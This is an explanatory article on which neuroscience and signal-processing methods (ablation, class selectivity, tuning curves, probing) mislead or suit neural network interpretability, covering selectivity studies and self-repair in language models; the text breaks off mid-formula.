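# Neuroscience and signal-processing methods that misled neural network interpretability, and those that fit

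## What a borrowed method assumes about a neural network

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how an artificial neural network produces its outputs by examining what happens inside it. Engineers choose a network's general shape but do not write the rules it follows. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good enough, and the finished network comes without a description of how it works. Neuroscientists have worked on a similar problem in brains for more than a century, so interpretability researchers borrowed many of their tools, along with some from signal processing, the branch of engineering that deals with sounds, images and other measurements. Some of these tools worked well, but others gave clean, repeatable and wrong answers because they rested on an assumption that the network did not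 satisfy.

### Inside a network

A neural network transforms its input, such as an image or text, in a series of steps called layers. The activity of a layer is a list of numbers, and a unit is one position in that list. In most networks a unit is a single artificial neuron. In convolutional networks, the standard design for images, it can also be a feature map, the grid of responses that one filter gives across the image. A layer typically takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. A common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

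We can picture the activity of a layer with 1,000 units as a point in a space with 1,000 axes, one for each unit. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of units, and it may run along an axis or at an angle to all of them. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a dog's snout. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) works from the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. Under this hypothesis, if two features are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, and their directions are W₁ and W₂, the activity of the layer is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The stock example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. Subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a result near the embedding of "queen".

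Modern language models are transformers, which split text into tokens that are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token starts as a vector called an embedding, and each layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum of the embedding and these additions the residual stream. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

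Attention layers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) alternate along the stream. An MLP contains ordinary artificial neurons and works on each token position separately. An attention layer consists of several attention heads in parallel, each of which copies information from one position in the text to another. For position i, a head computes a weight Aᵢⱼ for every position j, extracts a vector vⱼ from each, and adds a transformed version of the weighted sum Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ to the stream at position i.

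After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The model then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum and the final matrix is linear, a researcher can split a logit into contributions from the embedding and from each layer or head, though a rescaling step needs some care. For instance, the contribution directly from the embedding helps make "Obama" likely after "Barack".

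### What the methods were for

In a lesion study, researchers infer what a brain region does from the abilities an animal or patient loses when the region is damaged. The counterpart in a neural network is ablation, in which researchers replace a component's output with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and measure how the network's behavior changes.

A tuning curve plots a neuron's response against some property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a line, to find out what the neuron responds to. In the most famous work in this tradition, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges in a particular part of the visual field. With an artificial network, researchers can also generate the image that activates a unit most strongly.

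Decoding works in the opposite direction, by training a classifier to predict, from recorded activity, what a person is looking at or doing. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* that brain-imaging researchers developed this technique, called multi-voxel pattern analysis, to learn what information activity contains, beyond where it rises or falls. In interpretability the classifier is called a probe, and Keller and Eisenmann regard linear probing as essentially the same method.

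Similarity analysis compares two systems whose neurons do not correspond one to one. The researcher presents the same stimuli to both, tabulates which pairs of stimuli produce similar activity in each, and compares the two tables. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced this version in 2008 to relate different kinds of brain measurement. Canonical correlation analysis, a much older technique, looks for directions in one system's activity that correlate with directions in the other's. Researchers often combine such comparisons with dimensionality reduction, which summarises the activity of many units by a few directions, usually the ones along which activity varies most.

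Sparse coding describes each signal as a sum of a few elements from a large dictionary. Vision scientists used it to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond most strongly to edges. Natural images can be built efficiently from a dictionary of small edges. Interpretability researchers use a related method, the sparse autoencoder, which is a network trained to express another network's activity as this kind of sum. He et al. call it in some ways the opposite of dimensionality reduction, because it looks for more concepts than the layer has units.

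Fourier analysis represents a signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Engineers use it to find periodic components that are hard to see in the raw signal, and neuroscientists use it to measure brain rhythms.

### Three assumptions that recur

Modularity is the assumption that parts have separate functions, so that removing one reveals its function. This works for a household fuse box, where you can learn what a fuse supplies by pulling it and seeing the kitchen go dark. But if later layers of a language model make up for a deleted component, the deletion may change little even if the component was doing a great deal. Modularity is also a matter of degree. He and colleagues use "functional specialisation" when a function consistently recruits only part of a system, and call the system modular when that specialisation is very pronounced.

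Locality is the assumption that a function is carried out in one identifiable place. Timekeeping in a pendulum clock is local because the pendulum does it, whereas a flock of birds turns because every bird steers by its neighbours. Locality is easy to confuse with modularity, but either can hold without the other. If a single component does all of a network's addition and all of its spelling, addition has one location, but removing that component damages both abilities. If ten components each do a tenth of the addition and nothing else, each component has only one function, but addition has no single location.

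A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture itself singles out, so that a researcher can expect single units to mean something. The neurons in a transformer's MLP layers have a privileged basis, but word embeddings do not. The next layer multiplies each embedding x by a weight matrix W. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M and replace W with WM⁻¹, the next layer computes WM⁻¹Mx, which equals Wx. The model behaves identically even though the embeddings have different coordinates, so the architecture does not single out the original ones.

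When a layer applies a non-linear function to each unit separately, rotating the inputs and then rotating the outputs back can change the result. For example, if two units have weighted sums of (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). Rotating the sums by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The axes therefore matter to the computation, which makes them a privileged basis. This makes features more likely to line up with the axes but does not guarantee it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues treat a privileged basis as the minimum condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable. They expect features often to miss the axes, especially where a layer represents more features than it has units.

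By the same algebra, the residual stream should have no privileged basis, since every layer reads from it and adds to it through matrices that could absorb a rotation. But Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers, some coordinates of the stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If features lay in arbitrary directions, each would be spread over all the coordinates and no such outliers should appear. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reproduced the effect in a 200-million-parameter model, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280.

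They then tested whether the model depended on those axes. Randomly rotating a trained model, with its normalisation step simplified to have no preferred axes, barely changed its performance. Models trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers also performed essentially as well as the original. The computation therefore doesn't depend on the special coordinates, even though ordinary training produces them. The researchers provisionally attributed the axes to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales each coordinate's update separately, but said they had not conclusively proved this.

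The algebra is still correct, but the finding shows that reasoning from the architecture alone can miss effects of training. It gives no reason to think that an outlier coordinate represents anything a person would recognise.

Lesion studies depend most on the assumption of modularity, while tuning curves for single units depend most on the assumption of a privileged basis. Researchers assume locality when they stimulate, restore or edit one place in a network and conclude that the function is located there. Other methods depend on other assumptions. For example, researchers who run decoding studies often assume that the network uses whatever information the probe can find.

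### Why borrowing looked safe

In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) made the optimistic case for borrowing methods from neuroscience. They thought researchers studying brains and those studying artificial networks were both asking how large numbers of connected elements transform a stimulus, stage by stage, into something like the recognition of an object. They went through neuroscientists' methods and found a use for each in artificial networks.

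Several findings made it look promising to borrow methods from neuroscience. In convolutional networks, early units respond most strongly to edges, intermediate units to more complex textures, and units in the final layer to whole object categories, much like the progression along the brain's visual pathway. Other researchers had used an artificial network's activity to predict brain activity. They found that intermediate layers best predicted activity in V4, an intermediate visual area, while the top layers best predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, which is further along the pathway. Dimensionality reduction also looked promising. Neuroscientists had found that the activity of large populations of neurons often keeps to a few dimensions, and artificial networks seemed to have far fewer independent parameters than their size suggested. In one study, most of a network's parameters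 could be predicted from about 5 per cent of them.

Researchers also have far better access to an artificial network than to a brain. Barrett and colleagues point out that researchers can measure the activity of every unit at once, in response to any stimulus, and that they know all the weights, which is equivalent to having a full wiring diagram of a brain. They can also ablate units exactly, and they know every stimulus the network has received and the learning process that set its weights. Chris Olah, who works on artificial networks, wrote in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that he was sometimes struck by how much easier his job was than a neuroscientist's. The first reason he listed was access to the responses of all neurons.

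The argument is still in use. Keller and Eisenmann contrast "perfect access" to a language model's activity with brain scans, where even the smallest element typically covers at least 27 cubic millimetres and averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. They take the overlap in methods as a hint that the two disciplines may be converging.

Barrett and colleagues pointed out several differences between artificial networks and brains. Artificial networks learn by backpropagation, which is hard to reconcile with biology, and they do not communicate in spikes. They also face different constraints, since a brain has to save energy while a network has to fit into computer memory. The paper called it an open question whether the two use similar representations, and so warned that methods suited to artificial networks might not suit brains. Most of the trouble in interpretability, however, came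 from using methods for studying brains on artificial networks. Barrett and colleagues also observed that full access to artificial networks had not yet brought an understanding of them, and concluded that neuroscience would need better experimental tools but that these would not be enough.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) had already tested how much complete access to a system helps. It applied lesions, tuning curves, frequency analysis and other standard neuroscience tools to a simulated chip of 3,510 transistors running three video games. The tools revealed plenty of structure, including transistors whose removal stopped only one of the games from starting, but they did not recover the chip's known organisation.

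### Resemblance and structural fit

Perfect access to a network solves a shortage of data, but it doesn't make a borrowed method's assumptions true. A neuroscientist who sees an animal lose an ability after a lesion has to consider whether the damage spread beyond the intended region. Someone who ablates a unit in a network doesn't have that problem, but neither of them learns from the result whether the missing part had a function of its own. If it didn't, a more precise measurement is still misleading. Recording has the same limitation. A complete set of tuning curves for the coordinates of a word embedding would be free of noise, but a different, equally valid choice of axes would change every curve.

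A network has structural fit with a borrowed method when it satisfies the method's assumptions. An artificial network can resemble a brain without satisfying them. It has many simple connected units arranged in stages, as a brain does, and sometimes the stimuli its units respond to most are similar too. This resemblance can be a good reason to try a method, but it does not justify the method's conclusions. For example, a researcher who knows that certain units respond to edges cannot predict from this what the rest of the network will do when one of them is removed.

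The assumptions did not always hold in the brain either. Barrett and colleagues report that, by 2018, several studies had found that clearly tuned neurons are relatively uncommon and that ambiguously tuned neurons often carry considerable task-relevant information, especially when analysed as a population. A network that closely resembled a brain in this respect would therefore be poorly suited to the study of single neurons.

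A method can also fit a neural network that has little resemblance to the system it was developed for. Fourier analysis needs periodic structure, which can be found in neurons, radio waves or learned weights. A method can also fit one part of a model and not another. In a transformer, it makes sense to ask what a single MLP neuron responds to, although the answer may be a jumble. The architecture gives no reason to expect that question to have an answer for a single coordinate of the residual stream.

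## Class selectivity as a guide to which units matter

The units of an image classifier form a privileged basis, and many of them respond to things a person can name. This makes it easy to assume that the network relies most on its most selective units. Systems neuroscience, which studies how groups of neurons process information, already had a measure of selectivity. Researchers could then use ablation to check whether the units that scored highest on it mattered most to the network.

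### The selectivity index

The measure needs a set of images sorted into classes, such as "cat" or "waterfall". A researcher averages a unit's activity over the images in each class. The highest of these averages is m_max, and the average across all the other classes is m_rest. The unit's class selectivity is then:

selectivity = (m_max − m_rest) / (m_max + m_rest)

A unit whose average response is 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1. If the unit is a feature map, the researcher first averages its responses across the image.

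The index is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how active a unit is. A unit that averages 0.009 for cats and 0.001 for the rest also scores 0.8, although its activity is a hundred times weaker. A unit that carries a little information about many classes gets a low score, even if that information is useful.

Recording what single neurons respond to had led to several Nobel Prizes, and artificial networks seemed to contain similar cells. Researchers looked for the images that activated each unit most and found units for dog heads and bicycle wheels. The "cat neuron" became the popular example. If a unit is active for cats and nearly inactive otherwise, its function seems to be recognising cats, and removing it should make the network worse. This prediction assumes that the network is modular and that the unit's function matches its tuning.

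### Removing the selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested the prediction. Ari Morcos and David Barrett also co-wrote the optimistic review of neuroscience methods from the same year. They used three networks:

- a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits
- an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes
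- a 50-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

They ablated one unit at a time by clamping its activity to zero. They then measured how much the network's loss, the error score that training reduces, rose on images left out of training.

On MNIST, there was almost no relationship between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it (rank correlation 0.095). Many highly selective units made almost no difference when removed. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. Pooling the layers may have made the correlation more negative, since selectivity rose with depth while the damage from ablation fell. On ImageNet, too, highly selective feature maps were no more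 important than unselective ones.

Units can still differ in importance. Earlier work on shrinking networks found that the total size of a filter's weights predicts the damage from removing it. Morcos and colleagues compared this total with selectivity and found no correlation on ImageNet and a negative one on CIFAR-10. They also tested mutual information, which counts what a unit's activity reveals about several classes, and found that it was generally a poor predictor of importance too.

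The paper was mainly about why some networks generalise, performing well on new images, while others only memorise their training examples. The researchers shuffled some or all of the labels in a training set, so that a network could get those examples right only by memorising them. They then ablated more and more units in random order. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true ones. Among 200 networks with the same architecture trained on the unshuffled CIFAR-10 labels, the five that generalised best likewise withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst.

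Morcos and colleagues reasoned that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so the network is more likely to need any given unit. A network that generalises well depends less on single units, selective or not. Batch normalisation, a common training technique that standardises each unit's activity across a batch of examples, made networks more robust to ablation and their units less selective. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance. They warned that explaining a network through its most selective units, or through the images that excite single units most, may be misleading.

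### Average accuracy and the worst-hit class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the damage was real but hidden by averaging over all classes. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place and had a unit that responded to beds. Removing the unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. When every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so a loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers it by only 0.06 points.

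Many other units had effects like the bed unit's. For more than half of the units in this network's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, while overall accuracy never fell by as much as 1 point. Almost any unit will look somewhat important if it is judged by the worst of 365 classes, because removing it is likely to change a few predictions somewhere. But the test set had 200 images per class, so a fall of 23 points means a net loss of 46 correct answers in one class. The classes that lost the most accuracy also matched what the units responded to, which random changes would not produce.

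With overall accuracy as the measure of damage, Zhou and colleagues found the same as Morcos and colleagues: more selective units did less harm. With the worst-hit class as the measure, more selective units did more harm. (The paper reports this second result as a negative correlation, but its signs run the opposite way from those of Morcos and colleagues.)

Which unit looks more important can depend on whether we measure overall accuracy or accuracy on the worst-hit class. Suppose a network has ten equally sized classes. Removing unit A lowers accuracy by 20 points on one class and has no effect on the others, while removing unit B lowers it by 3 points on every class. Overall accuracy falls by 2 points without A and 3 without B, so B looks more important. On the worst-hit class, it falls by 20 points without A and 3 without B, so A looks more important. Someone shrinking the network with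 little loss of accuracy should therefore keep B, but A is the unit to examine to learn how the network recognises the class A affects.

Even then, the index is only a rough guide. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each of the 365 classes, which class's accuracy would fall most if the unit were removed. On networks not used to train it, the classifier was right for 38 per cent of units, far better than guessing.

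They also tested whether units were special by ablating random directions in the same layers. These ablations did less class-specific damage than removing single units, as we would expect if the units were a meaningful basis. However, training affects how strongly a network concentrates class information in its units. Adding batch normalisation to the place network reduced the damage to the worst-hit classes. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks, which may have made single units there look less important.

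Other ablation studies support the idea that some units specialise. According to *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), some units mattered for most classes, some only for particular classes, and some for none. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle removed units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words from networks trained on images without labels. Each removal selectively impaired recognition, and the deficits were separable.

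### Selectivity combined with activity

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, asked whether the units from which a class is easiest to decode are also the ones the network needs. They tested groups of units, since removing one at a time often changes little. For each class and layer, they divided the units into a four-by-four grid of equal groups by overall activity and by selectivity, defined as the difference in average activity between that class and the others. They trained a linear probe on each group to identify the class, ablated the group, and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

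The probes did well both on groups that responded strongly to the class and on groups that responded more to everything else, because a unit that responds less to cats than to other things also carries information about cats. But removing the groups that responded more to everything else did not affect how well the network identified the class. Removing the group that was both the most selective and the most active did the most damage, usually far more than removing neighbouring groups. In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, removing this group from one layer lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking of classes, whereas "junco", a kind of bird, never fell by more than 60.

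Ablating the most selective and active group also did the most damage in the other three networks, though in two of them the other groups mattered more than they had in the first network. Hayne and colleagues argue that earlier studies found such a weak relationship between selectivity and importance because they ranked units by selectivity alone, which mixes very active units with barely active ones. Part of the pattern may come from ablating units by setting them to zero, which changes very active units a lot and quiet ones hardly at all. The experiment is therefore better evidence that decodability is a poor guide to importance than that activity is a good one.

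Class selectivity can be a poor guide even when damage is measured separately for each class. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find recurring patterns of activity in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a series of patches. In the deeper half of the network, ablating the patterns associated with a class hurt performance on other classes more than on that class.

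### Training a network to be less selective

All of these experiments ablate units in a trained network, so they cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Training adjusts every weight with the other units present, so the network may come to depend on a selective unit even if it could have learned the task without one. A harmless ablation is also ambiguous, because another unit may carry the same information or later layers may compensate for the loss.

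Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed the training instead. They added a term to the loss:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

Selectivity is averaged over the units in each convolutional layer and then over the layers, so that layers with many units do not dominate. Training minimises the loss, so a negative α pushes selectivity down and a positive α pushes it up. With α at zero, the network trains normally. The output layer was exempt because its units must be selective for the network to give an answer.

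They first trained an 18-layer network on Tiny ImageNet. With normal training, average selectivity was 0.35 and test accuracy was 51.57 per cent. At α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60 per cent. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12, about a third of its normal level, and accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from normal. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy by increasing amounts.

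Reducing class selectivity in a 20-layer network by a factor of about 2.5 had no effect on its CIFAR-10 accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. In another network, a fivefold reduction lowered accuracy by half a point. Increasing selectivity did much more harm. Even the smallest increase tested lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, and at α = 5 accuracy had fallen to about 25 per cent.

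The penalty might have moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units, which the index does not measure. Leavitt and Morcos looked for the combinations of units with the highest possible selectivity and found that this maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. So the penalty suppressed selectivity in much of the network, but near the output the network could still form directions that separated the classes.

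These results show that a network can classify images well with much less class selectivity than it normally learns, but not that selective units in a normal network are unused. A network trained without a unit that detects beds may recognise bedrooms in some other way, even if a network that has such a unit depends on it. The results also concern only selectivity for whole classes. Leavitt and Morcos cite Ukita (2018), who found that removing units strongly tuned to the orientation of edges did more damage than removing weakly tuned ones.

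### Selectivity early in training

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) examined why networks learn more selectivity than they need. It tracked selectivity in a 50-layer network over 90 epochs, or complete passes through the ImageNet training images. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs and settled at a lower level in the early and intermediate layers, but stayed high in the last group of layers.

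In the early and intermediate layers, removing class-selective units did more damage in the first epochs than later, but removing random units did even more damage throughout training. In the last group of layers, removing selective units always did more damage than removing random ones.

Ranadive and colleagues then applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the early and intermediate layers, starting at different points in training. A strong penalty, α = −20, clearly reduced final accuracy when applied from the start. When it began after the first epoch or later, the network did almost as well as one trained normally. They concluded that the selective units in the early and intermediate layers of a finished network are mostly left over from a brief period when they were useful. They speculate that the units provide a crude shortcut at first, when the network is close to linear and its layers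 represent images in similar ways.

The penalty in the timing result was so strong that it might also have disrupted early training for reasons unrelated to selectivity. At α = −1, it made little difference when the penalty began. Strongly rewarding selectivity during the first four epochs also hurt performance. The researchers take this as a sign that the network normally learns about the right amount of selectivity, but a general disruption of training could also explain it.

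Selectivity may also affect a network's robustness, not just its accuracy on ordinary test images. Ranadive and colleagues describe a second 2020 paper by Leavitt and Morcos, in which promoting selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks (small changes to an image designed to fool a network), but reducing it made them more robust to naturalistic changes.

### Comparing selective units with the brain

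Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, tested how closely selective units in artificial networks resemble selective regions of the brain. They searched 35 artificial networks using the standard procedure for finding brain regions that respond to categories such as faces, scenes, bodies and words. Every trained network had category-selective units, while the untrained networks had no robust ones.

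They then compared responses to 515 other images. In the simpler of two comparisons, the median correlation was 0.71 between matching brain regions in different people and 0.56 between the networks' selective units and the brain regions. A face-selective region of the human brain, for example, responds about equally to human and animal faces, but the networks' face units did not.

Dipani and Ratan Murty also ran lesion tests and found that the selective units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting responses in the corresponding brain regions. These tests measured how well a network predicts brain responses, so they do not settle whether the units matter for classifying images. But they show that units can pass the standard neuroscience test for category selectivity and still respond differently from the brain regions that the test was designed to find.

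## Lesion logic in language models that compensate for damage

A component may do a lot even when ablating it does little harm. In the experiments on image classifiers, another unit might have carried the same information. In language models, researchers have measured how the other components respond. When they remove one component, later ones often change their output in a way that makes up for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

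### Two units that cover for each other

Suppose a network works like an OR gate, giving the right answer whenever unit A or unit B is active, and both are active on every input we test. Removing either unit changes nothing because the other is still active, but removing both takes accuracy from 100 per cent to zero. Someone who ablated the units one at a time would conclude that neither had anything to do with the task, although the network needs at least one of them to answer correctly. With three such units, even removing any two would not change accuracy.

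Neuroscientists already knew of similar cases. In primates, two brain regions, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, can each trigger rapid eye movements. According to *Methods matter*, permanently losing one of them causes only transient deficits, but losing both causes persistent ones. A second lesion can even undo the harm of the first. In the 1960s James Sprague found that cats with damage to the visual cortex on one side ignored objects in the opposite half of their visual field, but responded to them again after he damaged the superior colliculus on the undamaged side. A common explanation of the Sprague effect is that the colliculus he damaged had been inhibiting the one on the other side.

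Temporary and permanent damage can also give conflicting results. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* recounts an example in songbirds from Otchy and colleagues (2015). Silencing a forebrain region caused a deficit by disturbing a second area downstream, and the birds recovered once that area had adjusted its activity. Temporary silencing can therefore make a region look more important than it is, while recovery after a lesion can make it look less important. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* reports that impairments from inactivating the auditory cortex are also often worst soon after the inactivation.

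A language model's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so it cannot recover by relearning. Any compensation happens while the model computes its next output, so researchers see no early deficit that could alert them to the compensation.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, finishes text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of them.

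Wang and colleagues developed path patching to find the heads that affected the output directly. Path patching runs the model on one sentence but replaces what a head sends along a chosen route with what it would have sent on another sentence. Here the other sentence contained three unrelated names, and the route led from the head to the output without passing through any other head. Three heads stood out as raising the logit difference. These heads attended mostly to the right name and copied it to the output, so the researchers called them name mover heads.

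They then knocked out all three heads at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same wording but three unrelated names. This removed the information about which name was correct. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. By the usual logic of lesion studies, the three heads would hardly matter to the task, even though they had the largest positive direct effects on the answer.

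When the researchers repeated path patching on the damaged model, other heads were now affecting the output directly. They selected the eight with the most influence and called them backup name mover heads. In the undamaged model, only four of these behaved much like name movers. Of the rest, two copied both names equally, one attended more to the first mention of the wrong name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

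The knockout removed three components together and still did not reveal most of the mechanism. A joint ablation reveals redundancy only if it includes the components that take over, and in GPT-2 small these were hard to identify before the ablation.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. A model that often has to run without some of its parts could benefit from learning replacements for them.

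### Direct and total effects in a larger model

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for the effect. They named it after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, although in the model an existing layer compensates for the damage.

Their analysis compares the direct and total effects of a layer. Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, which is its direct effect, and later layers use its output to add another 1. If we remove the layer and let everything downstream respond, the logit falls by 3, which is the total effect. Ablation can also lower the logit by less than the direct effect. If later layers had not been building on the layer's output, and they respond to its removal by adding 1.4 to the logit, the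 logit falls by only 0.6.

McGrath and colleagues gave a language model 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer. To measure the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and recalculated everything downstream. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect.

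In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Several later MLP layers, which lowered the logit of the preferred answer in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

A toy model separates these two kinds of response. Let u be the input, let x be an earlier component that normally passes u on, and let f be a later component that can respond to both. The output is:

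y = x + f(x, u)

In erasure, f(x, u) = −x. The later component cancels whatever the earlier one contributes, so y is zero whether x equals u or we set x to zero. In self-repair, f is zero when x equals u and equals u otherwise. The earlier component supplies the whole output in the intact model, and the later one supplies it after ablation, so y equals u in both cases.

Removing x has zero total effect on y in both versions. Under erasure, x makes no net contribution to y in the intact model, so an ablation study that finds no contribution is correct. The same finding is badly misleading under self-repair, because x produces the entire output. We can distinguish the two cases by measuring the later component's contribution in the intact model, which is −u under erasure and zero under self-repair.

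Real layers show both responses, but only partly. At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Removing a middle layer with a direct effect of 1 would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.3.

Compensation tracked the direct effect most consistently when layer 23 of 32 was ablated, where a straight line explained 92 per cent of the variance. This figure measures how closely compensation followed the direct effect from prompt to prompt, not how much of the damage was repaired. Almost all of the response to ablating layer 23 came from MLP layers erasing less. The strongest correlation is therefore poor evidence that spare layers take over the lost function, even though the paper counts both responses as compensation. Increases from attention layers made up more of the response when the ablated layer was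 earlier in the model.

### Single heads and the normalisation step

Removing a whole layer is a large disturbance, and factual prompts are a small part of what a language model reads. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary training text, using up to a million tokens per model. They found self-repair in models from several families, and defined its size as:

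self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. For some tokens there was almost none, while for others it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Some heads had substantial direct effects that were not clearly related to the damage from removing them. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation.

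One mechanism they found involves no replacement component at all. Before a transformer calculates its logits, a normalisation step such as LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the length of the stream as a vector. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. If nothing else responds, the change in the correct token's logit is:

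change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A 2 per cent change in the divisor produces nearly all the repair in the earlier example, without any other head or neuron changing its output.

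Rushing and Nanda estimate LayerNorm's contribution at around 30 per cent, but describe it in one place as a share of the self-repair and in another as a share of the head's direct effect. For a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and a self-repair of 0.3, LayerNorm would contribute 0.09 under the first description and 0.15 under the second. They present the figure as rough because such ratios become extreme when the direct effect is small.

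Rushing and Nanda also traced the erasure in MLP layers to individual neurons. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. They call this anti-erasure. A few neurons often accounted for much of it. In the language model Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases they examined. But the neurons responsible differed between prompts, and many others changed slightly in directions that partly cancelled out.

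Self-repair is puzzling because ablations never occur in normal use, so the ability to compensate for them seems to have no benefit. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components may work by improving a running prediction of the next token. In that case, a later head could perform a task simply because the residual stream still indicates that it needs to be done. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. But heads that perform some basic operations, such as attending to the previous token, did not seem to have replacements, so the explanation may hold only for some tasks.

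### Compensation as a fixed opposing gain

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that self-repair does have a single explanation. They claim that the components that seem to respond to damage are already connected to the damaged component in a way that opposes its signal. Ablation weakens that signal, so the opposition weakens too, which looks like compensation.

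An ordinary ablation cannot test this idea because it only compares the model with and without the component. In McGrath's toy model, self-repair was a switch that came on when x was missing. A component that computes u − x would also output zero when x = u and u when x = 0, but its output would change gradually in between. A researcher has to weaken x gradually to distinguish this component from a switch.

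Ahmad and colleagues did this in four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model they identified one or two "core" neurons that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then paired each true statement with a false version of it and moved the core neurons' activity between the two values. They called the setting the dose. At a dose of +1, the core has its normal activity, and at −1 it has the activity it would have on the opposite statement. At 0 it is halfway between them and carries no information about which statement the model has read. They fitted a straight line to the support that each later component gave to the correct verdict:

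E = own + γ × dose

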